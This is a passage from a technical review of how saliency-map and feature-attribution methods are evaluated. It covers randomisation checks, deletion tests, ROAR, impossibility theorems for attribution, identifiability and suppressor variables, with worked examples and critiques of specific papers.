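Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. With 50 copies, the similarity scores of gradient-based maps rose strongly, which made these methods look worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, which suggests that the noise removed by averaging accounted for only a small part of the gap. Averaging also changes what the test evaluates, because the plain gradient averaged over noisy copies is SmoothGrad.

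Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram and computes the histogram's entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result is

$$q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where e is the original map and ê the map for the random network. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a positive value, because a random network's map should be less orderly. But the histogram ignores where the scores are, so shuffling the pixels of either map leaves q unchanged. The test can also penalise a correct answer. If a random network's output barely depends on the image, its true LEG is close to zero everywhere. A perfectly flat map has an entropy of zero, so q is −1, the lowest possible value.

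Researchers continue to use the original check, often with a caveat. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticisms and treats the check as one diagnostic among several. One of its methods, SplitLRP, produced maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity "at full randomization" but keeps the trained values of the normalisation layers and some other components. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and adds a test that shuffles the image's pixels. An edge detector would pass the shuffling test because its output depends only on the image.

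The result of a randomisation check can depend on which layers are randomised and how the maps are compared. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising the layers cumulatively from the top gave a correlation of 0.02 at layer 4, while randomising layer 4 alone gave 0.92. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a map that a network for medical images produces along with its prediction. After full randomisation, the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, but the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative scores. If two unrelated maps each have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is about 0.96.

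Dembinsky and colleagues describe a complementary test in which the researcher alters the model without changing its behaviour. The saliency map should then stay the same, and any change in it counts against the method.

### Planted ground truth

Researchers who build the task themselves can know in advance which part of the image matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) used such tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to show that the outcome of a randomisation check depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct method would then produce similar maps for both.

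They therefore added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In a harder task, each image combined two small photographs, one from each of two groups of five ImageNet classes, and the label was the class of the photograph from the first group. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. In both tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation had failed this randomisation check on standard tasks.

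Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye and gave no overlap score. The rule they planted also doesn't always establish which region a map should mark. For an image with nothing added, the correct answer depends on the absence of a shape, so there is no obvious region to mark. And a network that is wrong on 23% of the pairs may not follow the planted rule on every image. Guided backpropagation does well on this test even though it cannot be consistent for any property of the function that a network computes.

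Synthetic data also allow numerical scores, such as the share of planted features found by Burns and colleagues' tests. But a task with planted features can be too easy to reveal differences between methods. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared on a synthetic dataset passed the full randomisation check.

A planted region does not determine what the scores inside it should be, so researchers must also choose an estimand before comparing methods. If they know the function, they can then calculate the correct scores, run the estimator with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 evaluations, and check whether the error shrinks at the predicted rate. Of the usual empirical tests, only this one measures estimation error directly.

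### Deletion tests

A deletion test masks the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how quickly the model's score for the class falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Both tests are popular because they use the network under study and need no known answer. They can reveal when a map ranks influential pixels low, but the network was usually not trained on images with grey holes, so the holes themselves may cause part of the fall in score.

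The position of the masked pixels can also carry information, which helps explain how Gupta and colleagues could find masks that support a label to which the network had given a very low probability. For one photograph of a bird, such a mask raised the probability of "frog" from at most 0.00001 to an average of 0.71. Gupta and colleagues still think image networks generally work well on masked inputs. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep their masked images closer to natural ones.

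Deletion tests and randomisation checks can produce opposite rankings. When Binder and colleagues masked pixels, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation had done worse than those two when they randomised weights.

A deletion test also has its own estimand. For a linear function with slopes wᵢ, replacing pixel i by the value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 1), the LEG is exactly (3, 1) and ranks x₁ first, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 0.3, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 1. A perfect estimate of the LEG therefore scores worse on this test than a rough estimate of the effect of removal. If the test instead darkens each pixel by a fixed amount K, the output falls by 3K for x₁ and K for x₂, and the LEG ranks the pixels correctly.

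ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim introduced in 2019, addresses the problem of unfamiliar images. For each saliency method, the researcher masks the highest-ranked pixels in all training and test images, trains a new network on the masked images and measures its accuracy. A large loss of accuracy counts as evidence for the method. Because the new network was trained on masked images, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the loss.

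However, ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the network that the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original network uses x₁ and ignores x₂, which always equals x₁. A correct map marks only x₁, but once x₁ is masked, the retrained network can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct map appears worthless. The mask can also reveal the label. If a method tends to mask the left side of cat images and the right side of dog images, the new network can learn to predict the class from the position of the mask. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, since testing six methods at five masking levels means training 30 new networks.

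### The experiments behind LEG-TV

Luo and colleagues tested their estimators on 500 ImageNet images with VGG-19, a standard image classifier. They allowed 6,000 model evaluations per image for every method that does not use the network's internals, and added Grad-CAM for reference. The table gives the average share of the image they had to mask before the predicted class changed, masking the highest-ranked parts first. Standard errors are in brackets, and a smaller share is better.

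| Method | Shift by 100 brightness levels | Black | Image mean | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, plain average | 0.163 (0.012) | 0.062 (0.005) | 0.118 (0.006) | 0.069 (0.004) |
| LEG-TV | 0.170 (0.012) | 0.056 (0.004) | 0.116 (0.006) | 0.068 (0.004) |
| KernelSHAP | 0.251 (0.017) | 0.059 (0.004) | 0.074 (0.004) | 0.060 (0.003) |
| LIME | 0.269 (0.016) | 0.111 (0.008) | 0.161 (0.010) | 0.084 (0.006) |
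| C-Shapley | 0.380 (0.018) | 0.101 (0.006) | 0.131 (0.007) | 0.105 (0.006) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.318 (0.018) | 0.086 (0.006) | 0.115 (0.006) | 0.089 (0.006) |

C-Shapley is a fast approximation to the Shapley value for data with a grid or chain structure. The plain average performs better than KernelSHAP when the mask shifts the brightness, but worse when the mask is the image mean. If the averages are treated as independent, these differences are about four and six standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that LEG and LEG-TV "consistently deliver a better performance" does not fit these results.

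The linear example suggests a reason for the reversal. The brightness mask darkens pixels with positive scores and brightens those with negative scores, always by the same amount, and for a linear function this is exactly the change that the LEG predicts. KernelSHAP estimates the effect of replacing a region with other content, which is closer to what the mean mask does. VGG-19 is not linear over such large changes, so this can only be part of the explanation. The methods also scored different features. LEG, LEG-TV and C-Shapley scored 8 × 8 pixel patches, while KernelSHAP and LIME scored superpixels.

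How the methods compare also depends on how the results are summarised. With the brightness mask, the class score fell sharply within the first 2% of masked pixels for KernelSHAP and LIME, and LEG overtook them only later. Luo and colleagues argued that the important quantity is the share of pixels that must be masked to change the class, and introduced it as a new metric. A user who can inspect only a few pixels might prefer the score after 2%. In the supplement by Luo and colleagues, a smaller deletion test on 100 MNIST images favoured LEG and LEG-TV under three of four masks.

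For the randomisation check, Luo and colleagues collected 30 images from the web and randomised VGG-19 from the last layer down. The LEG-TV maps lost their pattern after the first or second step and ended up close to zero or like random noise. Maps from the plain average did the same, so the smoothing penalty was not the cause. Luo and colleagues judged the maps by eye and report no similarity scores, although Adebayo and colleagues warned mainly that visual inspection is unreliable. A version of LEG-TV with every sign reversed would also have passed this check.

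None of these experiments measures how far an estimate is from the true LEG, which is what the theorem is about. The researchers had access to VGG-19's gradients, so they could have computed an accurate reference map by running SmoothGrad on many noisy copies with the same noise distribution. Comparing LEG-TV with that map at 6,000 evaluations would have tested the proof's practical value. The deletion test cannot replace this comparison, because its result depends on both the estimation error and the choice of estimand.

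The choice of perturbation still needs testing, which a convergence proof does not do. The LEG has a consistent estimator even when the noise is so weak that the network's output hardly changes and the map is almost zero. Luo and colleagues chose σ ≈ 0.02 by trying different perturbation sizes on many images until the predictions changed but the images still looked much the same. The deletion results are also useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if part of an image were replaced by its average colour. KernelSHAP did better for that purpose, and a tighter error bound for LEG-TV would not change this.

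| Justification | What it tests | What it can rule out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency proof | Convergence to a stated estimand | Persistent error with unlimited evaluations | Accuracy with a given number of evaluations, or usefulness of the estimand |
| Finite-sample bound | Error with a given number of evaluations | Errors above a stated size, with a stated probability | Usefulness of the estimand |
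| False discovery control | Expected share of false reports | Lists that are mostly wrong on average | That the list includes everything important |
| Axioms | Formal properties of a score | Formulas that lack a property the user needs | Accuracy of an estimate |
| Visual plausibility and box overlap | Agreement with what people see in the image | Maps that miss an object the network is known to use | That the map depends on the network |
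| Randomisation check | Change in the map when the weights change | Maps that stay the same when the estimand changes | Accuracy, since pure noise passes |
| Deletion test | Fall in the class score under one kind of mask | Rankings that miss pixels with a large effect under that mask | The ranking under another mask, or the size of the estimation error |
| ROAR | Accuracy of a new network trained without the top pixels | Claims that the masked pixels were indispensable for the task | What the original network used |
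| Planted ground truth | Recovery of a known region or score | Methods that fail on a case with a known answer | Accuracy on networks and images without a known answer |

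## Consistent estimates that do not answer the user's question

A user can know a saliency map's estimand exactly and still not know what they wanted to know about the model. The objection has three premises:

- With enough model evaluations, a consistent estimator gets as close as the user likes to its estimand.
- The user wants to know how the model behaves, for example whether a higher income would make it more likely to approve a loan.
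- Two models can have the same value of the estimand and still behave differently in that respect.

If all three premises hold, even a perfect estimate may leave the question open. A consistency proof establishes the premise about convergence, and the one about users is hard to dispute. Whether such pairs of models exist depends on the estimand, the question and the range of models the user must allow for. For instance, if the user knows that the model is linear, its scores under most methods reveal how it behaves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such pairs exist for a large class of models and for every complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

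### The question as a hypothesis test

Their user wants to know how the output changes when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. Let F₀ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true and F₁ the set for which the alternative is true. The user sees only the attribution Φ(f), and a test h converts it into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The quality of the test depends on two numbers:

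$$\text{specificity}=\inf_{f\in F_0}\left[1-h(\Phi(f))\right],\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\inf_{f\in F_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the lowest probability across models that a user keeps a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user rejects a false one. There is no sampling error, because each model is fixed and its attribution is exact. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the null hypothesis with probability r has a specificity of 1 − r and a sensitivity of r. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing.

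Their Theorem 3.3 shows that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem assumes that the baseline sometimes takes values of feature j outside the range the user is asking about. A black baseline does this for any pixel brighter than δ. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this if the behaviour inside the range is also piecewise linear.

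### Models with the same attribution

The proof constructs two models that differ in the way the user wants to test but have the same attribution. For example, suppose a model has a single feature with a present value of 0 and a baseline of −1, and the user is asking about changes of up to 0.2. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(0) − f(−1), however the model behaves between those points. Each model below is linear between −0.2 and 0.2 and constant to the right of 0.2. To the left of −0.2, it follows another straight line that passes through its value at −1. The last two columns give the LEG under normal noise with standard deviation σ.

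| Model | Output at −0.2, 0 and 0.2 | Output at −1 | Attribution | LEG, σ = 0.05 | LEG, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2, 0, 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.21 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| D | −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Models A, B and C all have an attribution of 0.5, although a small increase in the feature raises the output of A, lowers that of B and does not affect C. A test that rejects the null hypothesis with probability r when the attribution is 0.5 does so for both A and B, so its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, which gives the theorem. Model D behaves exactly like A near the input but has an attribution of zero. This matters in practice because researchers in a study of cancer trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an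 eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. Completeness then fixes this score as in the table. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for questions about groups of features.

The LEG is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, but the table shows that wide noise causes the same problem. At σ = 1, model B has a positive LEG, although its output falls as the feature rises near the input. The narrow noise stays almost entirely within the range the user is asking about, and with it the LEG gives the right answer for all four models. To cancel a local slope of 1 in the LEG, a model needs a slope of about −2.15 everywhere outside the range at σ = 0.2, and about −15,800 at σ = 0.05. A user who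 can rule out models that steep can therefore trust the sign of the LEG, provided the noise is narrow compared with the changes they care about.

### When gradients succeed

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast their theorem with a positive result for the gradient. The task is to decide whether moving the feature by up to δ can change the output by more than δε, or by at most δε/2. They state that for every ε there is a δ for which a gradient-based test has specificity and sensitivity of 1. Complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing on this task.

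As printed, the positive result requires one δ to work for every model, but the proof chooses δ separately for each one. No single δ can work in a rich class, because a model can be flat up to a distance of δ/4 from the input and then rise steeply, yet have the same zero gradient at the input as a constant model. The result holds if no model in the class has a second derivative larger than M. The change in output then differs from the linear estimate from the gradient by at most Mδ²/2, which is small enough to separate the two cases when δ is at most ε/(2M).

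### Average performance and experiments

A method can be unreliable in the worst case and still usually be right, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over models. One of their examples is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. They claim that the attribution and the derivative have opposite signs for at least a quarter of such models whenever the mean square of the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. Their proof omits a term for the baseline's mean, so it works only if that mean is zero, and the claim is false for some other baselines. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ for 31% of models. With a single baseline of 0.866, which also meets their condition, the signs differ for only 1.3%, because the attribution then measures the change in f over a short distance, which resembles the derivative.

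Their experiments used networks trained on five tabular datasets, including ones on credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature gives the higher average output, and the other was to decide whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the right answers by making 20 copies of each example with that feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. To predict these answers from the attribution, they compared it, or its absolute value for the sensitivity task, with 40 different thresholds.

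SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so the user can learn more about them from a local slope.

These results support the theorem less directly than they seem to. The researchers estimated SHAP from a limited number of samples and, for images, masked groups of pixels instead of single ones. Some of its errors may therefore be sampling or approximation errors. The gradient had no sampling error and still failed on images, although the theorem does not apply to it. Rounding may have contributed, since the network's output sometimes did not change when they used a smaller range. For SmoothGrad, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.32 on pixels scaled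 between 0 and 1, about three times the largest change in the task. Its estimand was therefore a poor match for the question, as in the last column of the table above.

### Querying the model directly

Since the question is about the model's outputs near x, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model there. To find out whether a watermark affects a prediction, for example, the user draws n random settings of the watermark's p pixels, raising each by up to δ from its present value, and reports an effect if any output exceeds the original one. This test never reports an effect that is absent. To guarantee that it finds real effects, the user has to know a limit L on how fast the output can change. For an effect of at least ε, Bilodeau and colleagues give a sensitivity of

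$$1-\left(1-\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

For ten pixels, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they say that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity above 90%. This is too optimistic, because the formula assumes the output exceeds the original throughout a cube with sides of 2ε/L. If the largest effect is in a corner of the allowed range, only a cube with half that side lies inside the range. With ten pixels, the smaller cube has 1/1,024 of the volume, so a sensitivity of 90% takes about 22 million random evaluations.

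A fixed grid is much more efficient. Three evenly spaced values per pixel put every possible setting within 0.0084 of a grid point, so at least one of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 evaluations must detect an effect of 0.01. The number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of pixels, reaching 3.5 billion for 20 pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a model can have an effect in only one small part of the range.

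Questions about averages take far fewer evaluations to answer. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising a feature gives a higher average output than lowering it, and the output lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 5,900 evaluations are enough to estimate the difference between the two averages to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many other features the model has. The estimator is consistent, and it estimates the quantity the user asked about. The objection therefore applies to choosing an estimand before specifying the question, not to requiring consistency.

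### Identifiable explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a broader version of this argument that also covers methods for examining a network's internal workings. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the salmon's brain because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

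The paper describes an interpretability task by a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The average error of an explanation e is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\left(q(\text{network}),\,q(e)\right)\right],$$

where q(·) is the answer to question q. A task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the smallest average error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Estimating the LEG is such a task if the noise varies in every direction. The questions ask for the change in output under random perturbations, the permitted explanations are linear functions, and D is the squared error.

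The LEG of model B at σ = 1 illustrates the four kinds of failure that the paper distinguishes.

| Failure | LEG of model B, σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | Goes to zero as the number of evaluations grows |
| Poor fit of the best permitted explanation | The line explains only 22% of the variation in the output |
| Non-identifiability | Absent, since there is one best slope |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The slope is positive, but a small increase in the feature lowers the output |

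Consistency removes only the estimation error. The analyst can detect a poor fit from the model evaluations alone, but must know which changes the user cares about to detect a mismatch with the user's question.

The paper gives a small example of non-identifiability. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for the part of this network that produces the output, and tests each candidate by setting the other units to 0. A alone, B alone, and the two together each reproduce every output. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two units alike can break it. Collecting more inputs does not help, because all three candidates give the correct output on every input, so if a search algorithm returns only one of them, the choice is arbitrary.

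Intervening on single units resolves the tie. If the researcher sets A to 1, the network's output is always 1, but an explanation containing only B predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. Only the explanation with both units passes all such tests. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

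Adding questions or restricting the permitted explanations can therefore make a task identifiable. If some permitted explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions cannot make the task identifiable, because every explanation that answered all the original questions correctly also answers the remaining ones correctly.

### Randomised networks as null models

To guard against dead-salmon results, the paper recommends repeating an analysis on networks with random weights. The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits its network, and computes it for the trained network and the randomised ones. The p-value comes from the same formula as in the Interpretability Randomization Test, with the randomised networks in place of the refilled images. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. In one experiment, the researchers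 trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly more accurate at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomised copies of BERT. If the researchers had compared the classifiers only with guessing, the result would have looked like a discovery about what BERT had learned.

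For saliency maps, the paper suggests setting T to the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the input. The randomisation checks of Adebayo and colleagues instead compare the maps with each other. The correlation test does not measure accuracy either, because a perfect method would have a correlation of 1 for the trained network and every randomised one, giving a p-value of 1. It shows whether an explanation fits a trained network better than an untrained one, which is relevant to claims about learning but not to claims that the map correctly describes a particular network.

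### Rankings under collinearity

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (strongly correlated). They call a ranking faithful if it orders features by their importance in the model, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

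To prove this, suppose one possible model gives more importance to income than to debt, and another does the opposite. A complete ranking must place one above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that training can produce models with opposite orders. Training need not produce such models even when features are correlated and the algorithm treats them alike, although Caraker and colleagues argue that it must. Suppose the outcome equals x₁ exactly, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Least-squares regression treats the two features alike, but on almost any random sample of the data it gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 and x₂ a coefficient of 0. We should expect opposite orders when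 the features are also interchangeable, or nearly interchangeable, as predictors of the outcome. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms only that the conclusions follow from the formal assumptions.

Their numerical predictions are also rough. For boosted decision trees, which add many small trees one after another, the basic theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the model uses the dominant feature 5.26 times as often as its correlated partners. The measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. The paper calls such predictions order-of-magnitude estimates. It also states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

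The practical warning has more support. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging importance over many retrained models and reporting ties. But their theorem concerns overall rankings across retrained models. An auditor explaining one prediction of one deployed network does not need a ranking that other networks share, so the theorem does not limit the LEG or any other saliency map of that network.

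### Replies to the objection

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that a worst-case theorem may not describe trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity and sensitivity by the worst case, so a test that is right for all but one model in each set can still score zero on both. Training does not pick models at random from all those a network could represent, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the data or the learning algorithm might help in practice. They found little sign of such help in their experiments on SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but they tested changes to one feature at a time, and few people use a saliency map to ask about a single pixel. The reply would be stronger if researchers could identify a property of trained networks that makes attributions informative and then check for it in a given network. One candidate is a limit on how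 quickly the slope changes.

Evidence can settle a claim that is narrow enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example from research on network components. The average effect of disabling a component is identifiable, because a researcher can disable it and measure the result. This doesn't identify the component as the place where the network performs a task, since another component may be able to do the same work. Similarly, a LEG can support the claim that the output tends to rise with a pixel under a stated kind of noise, but not the claim that the network "looks at" that pixel.

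Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how much it can help to choose an estimand that better matches the user's question. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a list of thousands. Researchers often use correlation to find the features behind a behaviour, then switch them off and expect the behaviour to change. Guo and colleagues prove that these correlations generally do not determine the effect of an intervention, because two models can agree on all naturally occurring activations but differ along the direction in which the intervention moves them. The model's gradient does determine the effect, to a first approximation. Across four combinations of language model and autoencoder, when switching off a feature had an effect, gradients correctly predicted its direction in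 91–97% of cases, compared with only 17–35% for a linear regression on the activations.

Finally, a number can be useful without determining everything about the model. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Bordt and colleagues (2025) regard explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. On this view, users go wrong only when they treat the statistic as the answer to a different question, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is no more alarming than the fact that two countries can have the same mean income but different income distributions.

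*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view for questions about what can be observed, but objects that many claims are about interventions. The objection is weaker for saliency maps than for claims about a network's components, because estimators such as the LEG already use the model's outputs on deliberately changed inputs. The statistic describes the average effect of those changes, so its usefulness depends on how closely they resemble the changes the user has in mind.

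## Recovering the features that matter in the data rather than in the model

Some users want to know which changes a model responds to only so that they can learn about the data. A biologist who trains a network to detect a disease in tissue images may want a saliency map to show her which structures are associated with the disease. She then infers that a marked region carries information about the label. This inference requires saliency scores that are accurate for her network and a network that approaches the best possible predictor as the training set grows. Even then she can be wrong, because the best predictor may depend on a feature that has no association with the label.

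### A useful feature that carries no information

Let the label s be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be a disturbance that is independent of s and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Feature 1 is s + d and feature 2 is d. In a photograph, feature 1 could be the brightness of an object under unknown lighting, and feature 2 the brightness of a grey wall behind it. The function

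$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1-x_2$$

predicts s without error. A linear model with no constant term learns it exactly from two training examples, unless one example is a multiple of the other. More training data and more model evaluations therefore cannot improve the result.

The gradient of f and the LEG are both (1, −1) everywhere, whatever the noise. A consistent map therefore gives feature 2 a weight of −1, although feature 2 alone predicts the label no better than chance. The sign of feature 1 gives the right label 84% of the time, and subtracting feature 2 from feature 1 before taking the sign raises this to 100%. Statisticians call feature 2 a suppressor variable because it helps by removing noise from another feature.

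Stefan Haufe and others used small examples of this kind in 2014 to show that the weights of linear models can mislead. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what more than ten explanation methods do with a suppressor. In their version, both features contain normal noise, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, and only feature 1 contains the label. The weights of the best classifier are then proportional to

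$$\left(1,\;-\rho\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\right).$$

Feature 2 has a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. If σ₁ is three times σ₂ and ρ is 0.8, its weight is 2.4 times that of feature 1, so selecting only the top-ranked feature would keep the wrong one.

The table shows the results of several methods on the exact example, for an input with s = 1 and d = −1, so the features are (0, −1).

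| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and LEG | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, marginal version | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, conditional version | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and the marginal Shapley value give all the credit to the feature that carries no information. Only the covariance gives it none. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which cannot be right for a linear function, but the correct formula also gives the suppressor a non-zero score for most inputs.)

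In the simulations in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), LIME, SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods also failed to reject suppressors. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

### What the map gets right

One can reply that the map is correct, because the model does depend on feature 2. Without it, the model would make mistakes on 16% of inputs. A map that gave feature 2 a score of zero would describe f badly.

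Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question whether a model like this "uses" the suppressor, since the model's output is statistically independent of it. The answer depends on why the suppressor changes. If the lighting changes, both features change by the same amount and the prediction stays the same, but if someone repaints the wall, only feature 2 changes, and so does the prediction. Saliency methods that perturb each feature separately describe the effect of repainting the wall.

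Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature a non-zero score only when that feature is statistically associated with the label. They argue that a method needs this property to be useful for checking models, for scientific discovery, or for choosing what to change in the world.

The argument is convincing when the goal is to choose what to change. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. A researcher who takes a high score for age to mean that the disease is related to age is mistaken, and more data would not correct the mistake.

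The requirement is too strict for checking models. An engineer who wants to know whether a repainted wall could fool a camera needs a map that marks the wall. Haufe and colleagues also point out that a high score for a protected attribute, such as gender, may only mean that the model removes gender-related variation from other features. Even then, changing only the recorded gender may change the model's decision, and an auditor may need to know that.

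Their broader recommendation, which does not depend on this property, is that researchers state the problem an explanation should solve, define a correct answer, and test methods on data for which that answer is known. They complain that LIME's creators never defined which features it should highlight, so "importance" came to mean whatever the algorithm computed.

### Scores that use the distribution of the data

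The remedy that Haufe and others proposed in 2014 is to replace each weight of a linear model by the covariance of its feature with the model's output. Researchers who decode brain signals still use it. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, for instance, computes

$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

to find out where in the cortex the information lies, because a decoder can give a large weight to a feature that only cancels noise. In the suppressor example this gives (1, 0). Wilming and colleagues found that some other scores also give the suppressor zero, including one based on how much the average output varies with the feature's value. All of them use the distribution of the data, so model evaluations alone are not enough to estimate them.

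A score computed for one feature at a time misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is x₁x₂. The two features together determine the label, but each alone is independent of it. A method with the statistical association property therefore cannot mark either as important. This is a serious limitation for images, in which a single pixel often means little without its neighbours.

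Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product of two features to make this point, although they print it with values of 0 and 1, for which each feature is in fact associated with the product. They look for a score that handles both combinations and suppressors. Their main example is a blood test for diabetes, taken by a patient who ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose level is

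$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and U is normal noise with a standard deviation of 10. At a glucose level of 130, the probability of diabetes is 21% if C is 60 but only 1% if C is 80, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. The conditional Shapley value therefore makes a large breakfast look like protection against diabetes.

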